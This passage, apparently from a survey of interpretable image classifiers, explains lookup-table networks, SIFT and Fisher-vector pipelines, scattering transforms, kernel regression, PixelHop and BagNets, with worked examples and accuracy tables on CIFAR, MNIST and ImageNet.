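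To fix this, they divide the filters into groups and add a small circuit, a router, that picks one group for each image. In the most efficient version, the groups share everything except the first level of each tree. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.56% to 70.28% with the same total number of filters. A router with random, untrained gates reached 69.35%, so nearly half of the gain did not require learning which group suits which image.

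On Tiny-ImageNet, the same method reached 13.35% and the ordinary gate network reached 10.55%. Both did better than guessing, which would get 0.5%, but the result is very poor even with 127 thresholds for each colour value.

The paper also reports 62.46% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which is hard to believe next to 70.28% on CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The CIFAR-100 network had fixed feature detectors and twice as many thresholds, but these seem unlikely to offset the difficulty of the extra classes. Another recent gate network reached only 29.5% on CIFAR-100. The 62.46% result needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

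### Copying a residual network into lookup tables

A lookup table generalises a logic gate to more inputs. A four-input table stores an output bit for each of the 16 input patterns, so it can compute any of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. Mommen and colleagues reached 98.88% on MNIST with two layers of 2,000 six-input tables and learned wiring.

In *ResoLUT*, Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) obtained far higher accuracy on photographs by training an ordinary ResNet, a black-box model, and then replacing its layers with lookup tables one at a time, from input to output. Each new layer learned to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced. They kept the remaining ResNet layers in place to help check whether the result was still useful.

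Within a layer, comparators first turn each number into bits, for instance by comparing it with 15 thresholds. Each small tree of five tables then reads 16 of these bits, and a counter adds up the trees' outputs. The network rescales this count and adds it to a running total for that position and channel, which serves the same purpose as a ResNet's shortcuts. The teacher also determines the wiring, since a tree is more likely to read a bit that correlates with what the ResNet's filter computes. In a small network for CIFAR-10, random wiring lowered accuracy by 15.6 points.

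| Dataset | ResNet teacher | Lookup-table network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.81% | 95.59% | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.44% | 78.87% | 4.57 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | 58.30% | 53.69% | 4.61 |

With twice as many trees, the CIFAR-10 network reached 95.66% without hand-designed features. This is over nine points above the best network of gates or lookup tables trained from scratch. Linear classifiers on raw pixels and Tsetlin machines seem to have no comparable ImageNet result. The ImageNet result is still 14 points below that of the wide residual network Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained at the same image size, partly because the teacher itself was weaker.

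The running total seems to make deep networks possible. A wire in an ordinary gate network carries a single bit, so a later layer can flip it or leave it alone but can't adjust it slightly. In an 8-layer network for CIFAR-10, Fojcik and colleagues found that rounding the total to three bits did not lower accuracy after some further training, while rounding it to one bit lowered accuracy by 4.85 points. Converting a 32-layer teacher network with shortcuts into a lookup-table version without them lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 15.8 points.

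The network that reached 95.59% on CIFAR-10 needs the equivalent of 13.3 billion gate operations per image, over 200 times as many as the gate network that reached 86.29%. It also doesn't consist purely of logic operations, since its counters, rescaling and running totals use integer arithmetic.

A bigger problem for transparency is that training made each layer approximate the unreadable features of a ResNet. A person can read any single table and say exactly when it outputs a 1. But the ImageNet version has 23 million tables, each only 16 bits long, and together they are about as hard to interpret as the ResNet they copied.

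## Hand-designed feature pipelines before 2012

The largest gate networks started from hand-designed edge and curvature detectors. Before 2012, researchers usually classified photographs using hand-designed features. The last step was often a linear classifier, which labels only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images correctly from raw pixels, so these pipelines show how much a very simple model can gain from better inputs.

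A typical pipeline described small patches of the image by the edges in them and matched each description to an entry in a learned vocabulary. It then added up the matches over the whole image and gave the totals to a linear support vector machine (SVM).

### Describing a patch by its edges

The most common description was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe published in its standard form in 2004. At each pixel of a patch, the program subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's, and the upper neighbour's from the lower neighbour's. If the differences are 30 and 40, the brightness changes by √(30² + 40²) = 50 in a direction 53 degrees from the horizontal.

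SIFT divides an image patch into 4×4 cells and the circle of directions into eight ranges of 45 degrees. Roughly, each pixel adds the strength of its edge to the total for its cell and direction. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, each measuring how strong the edges in one range of directions are within one cell. Brightening the whole patch by a fixed amount doesn't change these numbers, because they depend only on differences in brightness between pixels. Moving an edge slightly within its cell also has little effect on them, and this is the kind of change that makes raw-pixel templates fail.

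Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) use much the same totals, but compute them over a fixed grid of cells covering the whole image or a window. A linear classifier can take HOG features as input directly, and its weights form a template of edge directions instead of brightness values.

### Counting visual words

The vocabulary comes from k-means, an algorithm that places K centres among a large sample of patch descriptions. It repeatedly assigns each description to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average of the descriptions assigned to it. Researchers call the centres visual words.

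For example, suppose that a simplified description has only two numbers, the amount of left-right change and the amount of up-down change. The vocabulary has three words: "vertical edge" at (8, 1), "horizontal edge" at (1, 8) and "plain" at (1, 1). An image has four patches:

| Patch | Description | Nearest word | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 2) | vertical edge | 2 |
| 2 | (9, 0) | vertical edge | 2 |
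| 3 | (2, 7) | horizontal edge | 2 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | plain | 1 |

The word counts are (2, 1, 1), or (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) as shares of the four patches. If the SVM has learned the weights (4, −2, −1) and the bias −0.5 for "fence", the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. With the weights (−2, 4, −1) and the same bias, the score for "staircase" is −0.75, so the SVM labels the image "fence".

The score also splits exactly into contributions from the patches. Each vertical edge adds 1 to the score for "fence", the horizontal edge subtracts 0.5 and the plain patch subtracts 0.25. (BagNets later revived this way of adding up local evidence, with a neural network in place of the vocabulary.)

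Word counts ignore where the patches are, so a vertical bar gets the same counts on the left of an image as on the right. But shuffling a photograph's patches doesn't change the label the classifier gives it either. Many pipelines therefore restored some position information with a spatial pyramid, which counts words separately in several regions and joins the counts into one longer vector.

### What a Fisher vector adds

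The Fisher vector extends the word count by recording how patches differ from the word they are assigned to. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) replaces the k-means centres with a mixture of K bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. Word k has a mean μₖ, a standard deviation σₖ for each number in the description, and a weight wₖ, the share of patches that typically belong to it. A patch xₜ can belong partly to several words, and γₜ(k) is the share of it that belongs to word k.

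For an image with T patches, each word contributes two lists of numbers:

mean part: 1/(T√wₖ) Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

spread part: 1/(T√(2wₖ)) Σₜ γₜ(k) [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

The formulas come from differentiating the log-probability of the image's patches with respect to μₖ and σₖ. Roughly, they measure how the word would have to move or widen to fit this image better. The simplest case has one word, with mean 5, standard deviation 1 and weight 1, and patches described by a single number:

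| Patches in the image | Word count | Mean part | Spread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 0 | 2.12 |

All three images look the same to a classifier that uses word counts, but their Fisher vectors differ.

If each patch description has D numbers and the vocabulary has K words, the two parts together have 2DK entries. Including a count for each word would raise this to (2D + 1)K, but Sánchez and colleagues usually left the counts out because they hardly helped. They reduced SIFT's 128 numbers to 64 principal components and used 256 words, which gives 32,768 entries per region. A spatial pyramid with four regions (the whole image and three horizontal stripes) brings the total to 131,072.

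They tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of about 10,000 photographs covering 20 classes of object. A photograph can contain several classes, so the usual measure is mean average precision (mAP). It is 100% if, for every class, the classifier ranks all the photographs that contain it above all those that don't.

| Representation | Words | Entries per image | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 256 | 1,024 | 46.9% |
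| Mean part | 256 | 65,536 | 57.9% |
| Spread part | 256 | 65,536 | 59.6% |
| Mean and spread parts | 256 | 131,072 | 61.8% |
| Counts, best result | about 32,000 | about 131,000 | 56.7% |

Much of the Fisher vector's advantage over counts comes from its length. When the vectors are equally long, the advantage falls from 14.9 points to 5.1, and with 512 entries, counts do slightly better. Even at full length, the Fisher vector takes much less computation, because the program compares each patch with 256 words instead of 32,000.

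Some of its accuracy depends on adjustments that researchers found by experiment. The most important replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign. This alone raised mAP from 49.6% to 57.9%. The formula treats patches as independent, but a brick wall produces thousands of nearly identical ones, and the square root limits how far they can dominate the vector. Consistent with this explanation, the adjustment added 4.5 points when neighbouring patches overlapped heavily and only 1.8 when they didn't overlap.

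### The ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2012

Pipelines of this kind won the first two ImageNet competitions. Russakovsky and colleagues list the methods and top-5 errors of the entries:

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC-UIUC (winner) | SIFT and local binary patterns, two encodings, SVM | 28.2% |
| 2010 | XRCE (Xerox) | Fisher vectors, linear SVM | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | Larger, compressed Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 25.8% |
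| 2012 | ISI (University of Tokyo) | Fisher vectors and a related encoding, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Convolutional network on raw colour values | 16.4% |

AlexNet, which entered under the name SuperVision, finished 9.8 points ahead of ISI and made 37% fewer errors. The next two entries, from Oxford and XRCE, had error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%, so they and ISI reached almost the same accuracy with hand-designed features. None of the three improved on the 2011 winner, although the comparison isn't exact because the organisers changed some of the classes between years. In 2013, most entries used convolutional networks. A ResNet won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57%, about a seventh of ISI's, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

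The labels of the 2010 test set later became public, so the systems can be compared on the same images. Sánchez and colleagues list top-5 accuracies of 71.8% for the NEC-UIUC system, 74.5% for the best Fisher vectors and 83.0% for AlexNet. With 10,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, their Fisher vectors reached 21.9% top-1 accuracy and AlexNet's designers reached 32.6%, though the two groups averaged their results differently. Another deep network, which learned its features without labels, reached 19.2%, so depth alone wasn't enough to beat Fisher vectors.

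These results relied on very large feature vectors. For the winning XRCE entry, Russakovsky and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Sánchez and Perronnin, which used Fisher vectors with up to about half a million dimensions. At that size, each vector took 2 megabytes, so the 1.4 million images of the 2010 challenge would have filled almost 3 terabytes without compression. The 74.5% result used about a million dimensions per image.

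Sánchez and colleagues also did well with smaller vectors, reaching 73.1% with about 65,000 entries per image. A linear classifier on these vectors has 65 million weights for the 1,000 classes, fewer than half as many as one on raw 224×224 images would have. Without a published result for that raw-pixel classifier, the exact number of points the features add on ImageNet is unknown.

### Giving both methods the same augmentation

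AlexNet also benefited from data augmentation, an advantage unrelated to its features. Its designers trained it on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, while Sánchez and colleagues did not augment theirs. In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested how much this mattered by using the same augmentation for Fisher vectors and convolutional networks on PASCAL VOC 2007. They took five crops of each image, mirrored them to make ten versions, and trained a linear SVM on either the Fisher vectors or the outputs of a network's second-to-last layer.

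| Input to the linear SVM | Entries per image | mAP without augmentation | mAP with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | about 84,000 | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Convolutional network | 4,096 | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| Gap in points | – | 11.6 | 11.9 |

The network and the Fisher vector both gained nearly three points from augmentation, so the gap between them did not shrink. Colour explains only a small part of that gap. With augmentation, a network given only grey images reached 77.0%, nine points above the Fisher vector, and adding colour descriptions to the augmented Fisher vector didn't help.

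However, the network had learned its features from 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vector's vocabulary came from VOC's roughly 5,000 training images, so the 11.9 points partly reflect extra data. In the ImageNet competition, by contrast, everyone had the same training images but used different augmentation. If augmentation had added about three points to Fisher vectors there too, AlexNet would still have won comfortably.

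Augmentation can matter more when there are few images. In *HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), which classifies microscope images of cells, training on rotated copies raised the scores of both word counts and Fisher vectors by about four points. A convolutional network beat both when it was also trained on rotated copies. According to the paper, the network had too few images to train well without them, and the simpler methods handled the shortage better.

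### Learning the patches from pixels

The vocabulary can also be built without SIFT. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, ran k-means directly on small patches of CIFAR-10 images. They first adjusted each patch to a standard brightness and contrast, then whitened it with a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels. K-means needs whitening because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Whitening makes the centres sharper, and many of them then look like short edges at particular angles.

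To describe a new patch, the program measures its distance zₖ to every centre and computes

fₖ = max(0, average distance − zₖ)

If the distances to three centres are 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the outputs are 2, 1 and 0. Assigning the patch to a single word would give 1, 0 and 0, which doesn't show that the second centre was also close. The program calculates the distance-based outputs at all 729 positions of a 6×6 window, adds them up in each quarter of the image, and gives the totals to a linear SVM.

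With 4,000 centres, which gave 16,000 totals per image, this pipeline reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10, the best published result at the time. This is almost twice the accuracy of a linear classifier on raw pixels, but 14 points below ResNet-110. It is also higher than the accuracy of every single Tsetlin machine and every gate network trained directly on thresholded pixels described so far, though those models came years later. Whitening goes slightly beyond the rescaling that the definition of raw pixels allows, but no person chose which patterns the centres should match.

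Coates and colleagues also tried three more elaborate ways of learning the patches, including two kinds of neural network, but k-means did best. The number of features and the spacing of the windows mattered more than the learning algorithm. The same year, Coates and Ng raised the accuracy to 82.0% by stacking several layers of such features (*Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*).

### How much of the pipeline is readable

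Every step has a short formula, and the early ones are easy to interpret. A SIFT number measures edge strength, a k-means centre from CIFAR-10 is a small picture, and a word count is the number of patches assigned to a visual word. The results become harder to interpret as the steps combine. One entry of a Fisher vector might show that the patches close to word 37 have a higher twelfth principal component than usual, where that component is a weighted sum of 128 edge totals. The definition is exact, but it doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognise in the photograph.

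*Deep Fisher Kernels* improves accuracy by treating the whole pipeline as a five-layer network and training the vocabulary together with the SVM. The paper claims that this keeps the "geometric interpretability" of an SVM. The claim fits the last layer reasonably well, since an SVM separates classes with a flat boundary, but that boundary lies in a space with many thousands of dimensions.

These pipelines also do far more calculation than a person could follow. Sánchez and colleagues took about 10,000 patches from each image. Comparing 64 numbers per patch with 256 words takes about 164 million multiplications, which would take a person more than five years at one per second. At that rate, their best word-count model, with 128 times as many words, would take over 600 years, compared with about 120 for ResNet-50.

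Plain word counts still allow an exact explanation of a single decision, because the contributions of separate patches add up to the score. Colouring the photograph by these contributions would show which areas counted in favour of "fence". Sánchez and colleagues took square roots of both their counts and their Fisher vectors, so their patch contributions do not add up to the score.

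## Scattering transforms and fixed kernels

SIFT's edge totals change little when an edge moves slightly. The scattering transform, published by the mathematician Stéphane Mallat in 2012, extends this idea to patterns of several sizes and to several layers. A formula determines all its filters, and Mallat proved a limit on how much its output can change when an image shifts or bends. Scattering coefficients still count as hand-designed features because people chose the formula, though they derived it from general mathematics rather than by trial and error on photographs.

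### Filter, take the modulus, average, repeat

The filters are wavelets, which are short ripples that fade out on both sides. Each wavelet has a particular size and direction and consists of two filters offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the two filters give a and b at some position, the transform keeps only the modulus, √(a² + b²). This measures how strong the ripple is at that position, regardless of whether it falls on a crest or a trough. The transform then averages the moduli over a window.

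A signal of eight brightness values is enough to show each step. Suppose that the two filters compute

a = x[n] − x[n+2] and b = x[n+1] − x[n+3]

at each position n, with the end of the signal joined to its beginning. For the signal 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0, a thin bright line, the first position gives a = 0 − 0 = 0 and b = 0 − 8 = −8, so the modulus is 8. The eight moduli are 8 8 8 8 0 0 0 0, and their average, 4, is a first-order coefficient. Without the modulus, the average would be zero for every signal, because each brightness value is added once and subtracted once.

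Averaging discards information about how the moduli vary from place to place. To recover some of it, the transform applies a wider wavelet to the moduli, then takes the modulus and averages again. A wavelet twice as wide subtracts values four places apart instead of two. At the first position it gives 8 − 0 = 8 for both filters, so the new modulus is √128, or about 11.3. The other positions give the same value, so the second-order coefficient is also about 11.3.

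| Signal | Brightness | First moduli | First-order coefficient | Second-order coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0 | 8 8 8 8 0 0 0 0 | 4 | 11.3 |
| The same line, moved | 0 0 0 0 8 0 0 0 | 0 8 8 8 8 0 0 0 | 4 | 11.3 |
| Two fainter lines | 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 4 | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 4 | 0 |

Moving the line changes neither coefficient. Splitting it into two fainter lines doesn't change the mean brightness or the first-order coefficient, but the second-order coefficient falls to zero because the moduli no longer vary.

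For an image x, the two kinds of coefficient are

first order: |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ φ

second order: ||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂| ⋆ φ

where ⋆ means sliding a filter across the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, and φ is the averaging window. For MNIST, Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, used wavelets in six directions and three sizes, with windows about 8 pixels wide. This gives 18 first-order coefficients, 108 second-order ones and one plain average at each of 16 positions, or 2,032 numbers per digit. The first-order coefficients are close to SIFT's edge totals.

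They rarely needed a third order. In photographs averaged over windows of this size, third-order coefficients held 0.02% of the energy (the sum of the squared values). Second-order coefficients held only 1.5%, but including them removed about 30% of the errors on MNIST.

### What happens when an image shifts or bends

In the eight-value example, the average covers the whole signal, so the coefficients don't change when the line moves. With small windows on an image, they stay nearly constant only for shifts much shorter than the window. This limit is useful because a classifier needs to know roughly where a stroke is.

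The Fourier transform is a simpler way to remove the effect of shifts. It describes an image as a sum of waves that each cross the whole frame, and the strengths of these waves stay the same when the image shifts. But stretching an image by 5% turns a wave that repeats 100 times across the frame into one that repeats about 95 times, and the transform measures the two separately. Fine wavelets are less sensitive to stretching because each responds to a broad range of fine waves.

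Mallat's theorem makes this precise. Let τ(u) be the distance by which a deformation moves the pixel at u. For smooth deformations, the scattering coefficients change by at most

C · m · ‖x‖ · (max|τ| / 2ᴶ + max|∇τ|)

where C is a constant, m is the number of layers, ‖x‖ is the length of the image's vector of pixel values, 2ᴶ is the width of the window, and ∇τ is the rate at which the movement varies across the image. If a digit moves by one pixel and the windows are 8 pixels wide, the bracket is 1/8 + 0 = 0.125. If the digit instead stretches by 5% around its centre, the outermost pixels move by 0.7 pixels, and the bracket is 0.7/8 + 0.05, or about 0.14.

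None of the classifiers described so far has a comparable guarantee. However, the theorem limits only how much the features change, so a tiny deformation could still change the predicted class of a digit near the boundary between two classes.

### Accuracy with fixed features

Bruna and Mallat tried two classifiers on the scattering coefficients of MNIST digits. The first describes each class by its average and the main directions in which its members vary, then picks the class that fits a new digit best. The second is an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, which compares the new digit with stored training digits.

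| Training digits | Raw pixels, Gaussian SVM | Scattering, class models | Scattering, Gaussian SVM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 84.6% | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| 5,000 | 96.0% | 99.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 60,000 | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.57% | 99.47% |

With the full training set, the SVM on scattering features mislabelled 43 digits, and the convolutional network mislabelled 53. The best single convolutional network since then is 0.18 percentage points more accurate than scattering. Fixed features helped most when the training set was small. With 300 training digits, the class models made about a third fewer mistakes than the network, which had to learn its filters from the same digits.

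A linear classifier is easier to inspect than a Gaussian SVM. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, trained one on raw pixels, on fixed scattering coefficients, and on the output of a single layer of learned filters:

| Input to the linear classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 92.6% | 39.5% |
| One layer of learned filters | 98.7% | 73.5% |
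| Fixed scattering | 99.2% | 72.3% |

Scattering nearly doubles the linear classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and learned filters score only about one percentage point higher than scattering. Many of the learned filters also look like wavelets. Using fixed filters in the first layer therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, and the advantage of deep networks must come mostly from what their later layers learn.

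Oyallon and Mallat (2014), in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification*, reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian SVM. First-order coefficients alone gave 72.6%, and adding the second order raised this to 80.3%. They then slid the second wavelet across angles as well as positions, so that its output depends on how edge strength varies with direction, which helps to detect corners. This raised accuracy to 81.5%. The last 0.8 points came from using the labels to select about 2,000 coefficients, so the model has a small learned step before its classifier.

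The result is 11.3 points below ResNet-110 and about level with the stacked patch features of Coates and Ng. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (2015) reached 78.7%, within four points of that result, using little more than sums and absolute differences of pairs of values. On CIFAR-100, Oyallon and Mallat reached 56.8%, almost 12 points above the best Tsetlin machine but 30 points below the pretrained ResNet-50.

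Fixed scattering does badly on ImageNet. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) reports 26.1% top-1 accuracy for a linear classifier on the scattering coefficients. That is 54 points below a well-trained ResNet-50. The same paper lists 55.6% for Fisher vectors, although with a more powerful classifier.

A program can reconstruct the picture from the scattering coefficients, so lost information doesn't explain this failure. The coefficients form a 14×14 grid with 1,539 channels, or 301,644 numbers, about twice as many as the cropped image has. The theorem covers small shifts and deformations, which account for most of the variation among handwritten 3s. But two photographs of the same breed of dog can differ in pose, lighting and background, and no small deformation turns one into the other. *Generic Deep Networks with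 Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found no benefit from a third layer of wavelets on photographs of objects and concluded that later filters probably had to be learned.

### Adding learned parts one at a time

Mallat's group then added learning to scattering in small steps, so the gain from each step can be seen. Zarka and colleagues' 2019 network learns a dictionary of patterns. Zarka, Guth and Mallat's 2020 network learns how to mix channels between one set of wavelets and the next. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) keeps the mixing and removes almost everything else.

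| Model on ImageNet | Learned from labels before the classifier | Classifier | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | nothing | linear | 26.1% |
| Scattering | nothing | two hidden layers | 42.0% |
| Scattering with a dictionary, 2019 | dictionary, channel reduction | linear | 51.6% |
| Scattering with a dictionary, 2019 | dictionary, channel reduction | two hidden layers | 59.2% |
| Learned mixing, 2020 | mixing at each scale | linear | 57.7% |
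| Learned mixing and thresholding, 2020 | two kinds of mixing at each scale | linear | 70.3% |
| Phase collapse, 2021 | mixing at each layer | linear | 64.1% |
| Phase collapse with shortcuts, 2021 | mixing at each layer | linear | 69.9% |
| ResNet-18 | all filters | linear | 69.8% |

Only the model in the first row passes fixed coefficients directly to a linear classifier. The model in the second row also uses fixed coefficients, but its classifier has two hidden layers of 4,096 units each, and these units are as hard to interpret as those in any other network.

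The dictionary contains 2,048 patterns, each a list of 256 numbers. If β is the list of scattering values at one position, after a step that reduces the 1,539 channels to 256, the network looks for non-negative weights α that minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α

where D is the dictionary. The second term is an L1 penalty, and here it removes patterns from the description of an image instead of weights from a classifier. About 4% of the weights remain above zero, so around 80 patterns describe each position. The approximation discards a lot of β, but accuracy rises by 25 points with a linear classifier. Zarka and colleagues conclude that most of what it discards is clutter that varies within a class.

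Zarka and colleagues also tried adding a second learned matrix to the algorithm that computes α. This raised accuracy from 59.2% to 62.8%, but the output no longer came close to minimising the formula, so the formula no longer described what the layer computed. They kept the less accurate version for the rest of their analysis.

The 2020 network keeps the wavelets but learns from labels how to combine their outputs. At each position, the mixing step replaces the list of channel values with a shorter list of weighted sums, which the next wavelets filter. Mixing alone more than doubles the accuracy of fixed scattering on ImageNet. A further step expands the list, subtracts a threshold from each value, sets negative results to zero and shrinks the list again. A formula sets the threshold, so it is not learned. On CIFAR-10, this network reached 92.4%, compared with 91.2% for the small ResNet-20.

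Zarka, Guth and Mallat credited much of the improvement to thresholding, which reduces the variation within each class. A year later, Guth and colleagues found that thresholding was unnecessary in a network whose only non-linear operation is the modulus. Replacing the modulus with learned thresholds lowered accuracy considerably.

Their explanation, like the explanation of why linear classifiers fail, starts from the fact that averaging any image over all its shifts gives a uniform grey. When an image moves slightly, the pair of values (a, b) from a wavelet rotates around zero, while its length stays nearly the same. The angle of the pair is its phase. If the objects in a class can appear anywhere, all phases are equally common, so a and b average to zero for every class, and a linear classifier has no difference in averages to use. Taking the modulus removes the phase and leaves the length,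 whose average can differ between classes.

Ordinary networks can approximate the modulus by setting the negative outputs of four filters, each a quarter of a cycle apart, to zero and adding the results. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that standard networks learn to suppress variation within a class, much as scattering does by design.

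Keeping some position information helps. The shortcuts in the 2021 network, which pass on a and b alongside the modulus, add almost six points on ImageNet. Phase matters even more when the output must have a value for every pixel. For such tasks, *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) reports that preserving phase adds about one decibel, because the phase at an edge records the edge's orientation and which side is brighter.

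These networks match ResNet-18, a fairly weak baseline about ten points below a well-trained ResNet-50. They are also only partly transparent, because although a reader knows the exact shape of every spatial filter and the reason for every modulus, each channel after two or three rounds of mixing is a weighted sum of hundreds of earlier channels, with no stated meaning. Zarka, Guth and Mallat called understanding the learned mixing a major open problem.

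Fixed scattering works much better on textures than on photographs of objects, because a texture looks about the same everywhere in the frame. Bruna and Mallat correctly classified 99.8% of test images showing 61 materials. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses textures as a test case, looking for algorithms that explain how networks classify them.

### Predicting from similarity to the training images

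Kernel regression has no features to inspect. It uses a kernel, a formula K(x, x′) that measures how similar two images are, and its score for a new image x is a weighted sum of similarities to all n training images:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The weights come from solving n linear equations, which require the score of each training image to equal its label. (In practice, researchers often add a small penalty, so the match is not exact.)

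For example, suppose that the training set has one cat, labelled +1, and one dog, labelled −1. Each image has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The equations are

α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 1 and 0.5α₁ + α₂ = −1

and their solution is α₁ = 2 and α₂ = −2. A new image with similarity 0.8 to the cat and 0.6 to the dog scores 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the label is "cat". With ten classes, the method computes ten such scores.

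All the difficulty lies in choosing the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels has the usual problem with shifts. Neural tangent kernels get around this by borrowing the structure of a neural network. They count two images as similar if the same small changes to the network's weights would change its output for both:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ) · (∂f(x′)/∂wⱼ)

In an ordinary network, this quantity changes during training. As the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed value that depends only on the architecture and the two images. A program can then compute the similarity without building or training the network.

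*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for computing the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier pure kernel methods and 6 points less accurate than the corresponding finite network. The finite network was trained without batch normalisation, a standard training aid, so the gap between the kernel and the best networks was larger.

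Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, later reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10, a record for pure kernel methods at the time and 2.4 points below ResNet-110. They added altered copies to expand the training set twenty-fold, to a million images, and spread the computation over many graphics processors. Of the models described so far, only the lookup-table networks copied from a ResNet and the scattering networks with learned mixing are more accurate on CIFAR-10.

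With a million training images, the method needs a similarity for each of about 500 billion pairs. Even given a new image's similarities to all the training images, a person multiplying one per second by its weight would need more than eleven days to work out a single class score.

Kernel regression therefore shows that a classifier can have a specified formula without making readable decisions. It is more transparent than most classifiers in Lipton's algorithmic sense, because training amounts to solving linear equations, which have exactly one solution with a suitable penalty. One can also list how much each training image contributed to a label. But the list has a million entries, most of them presumably tiny, and the similarity between two frog images comes from a long calculation that doesn't identify what they have in common. A small decision tree gives a readable path to each label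 but has no such guarantee about its training.

### PixelHop

C.-C. Jay Kuo's group at the University of Southern California learned features from images without training a network in the usual way. *PixelHop* (Chen and Kuo, 2019) first collects the pixel values in a small neighbourhood around each pixel, for example 5×5 pixels in three colours, or 75 numbers. A variant of principal component analysis then reduces these numbers to fewer components. Each later stage does the same with the outputs of the stage before it, and so covers a larger area of the image.

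The program fits each stage once, in order, without later adjusting earlier ones. Ordinary networks instead use backpropagation, which sends the errors at the output back through all the layers to adjust them together. The program uses labels only after these stages, when a regression step compresses the features further and a classifier chooses the image's class. *PixelHop++* (2020) is a smaller version of the method. *E-PixelHop* (2021) makes a separate decision at each pixel, for every stage and several colour channels, then combines these decisions into one label for the image.

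Chen and Kuo report that PixelHop beat a classic convolutional network of similar complexity on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classic network is a modest baseline on CIFAR-10, where the strongest networks are much larger and deeper.

*E-PixelHop* describes every step of the earlier versions as explainable and the whole solution as "mathematically transparent". This fairly describes how the program obtains its weights, since each one follows from the statistics of the training images and the output of the previous stage. Individual decisions are harder to explain. A first-stage component is a small picture in which a person can often recognise an edge or a colour contrast. A third-stage component is a weighted sum of second-stage values at neighbouring positions, and each of those values summarises many first-stage values, so the component is about as hard to interpret as an entry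 of a Fisher vector.

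## BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches

Scattering networks and PixelHop have a formula or derivation for every filter, but their later features mix information from large parts of the image. BagNets use a deep neural network to compute features that nobody can interpret, but each feature depends on only one small patch, and the model chooses a label by adding up the evidence from all the patches.

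*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, a modern version of the pipelines that counted visual words. The name comes from "bag of features", the usual term for a method that ignores where each feature lies in the image.

### Keeping the receptive field small

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 ones. A 3×3 filter combines values from neighbouring positions, so each 3×3 layer widens the receptive field. If neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, one such layer widens it by 16 pixels. A 1×1 filter combines the channels at a single position, so it doesn't widen the receptive field.

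*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives the receptive field of an ordinary ResNet-50 as 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. Brendel and Bethge built three BagNets, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, each named for the width of its receptive field in pixels.

The network turns each patch into 2,048 features, and a linear classifier turns these into one score per class. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart, so BagNet-17 scores 26×26 = 676 overlapping patches in each image. The image's score for a class is the average of the patch scores:

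s = (1/N) Σᵢ (w·fᵢ + b)

where N is the number of patches, fᵢ is the list of features for patch i, and w and b are the weights and bias for the class. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities.

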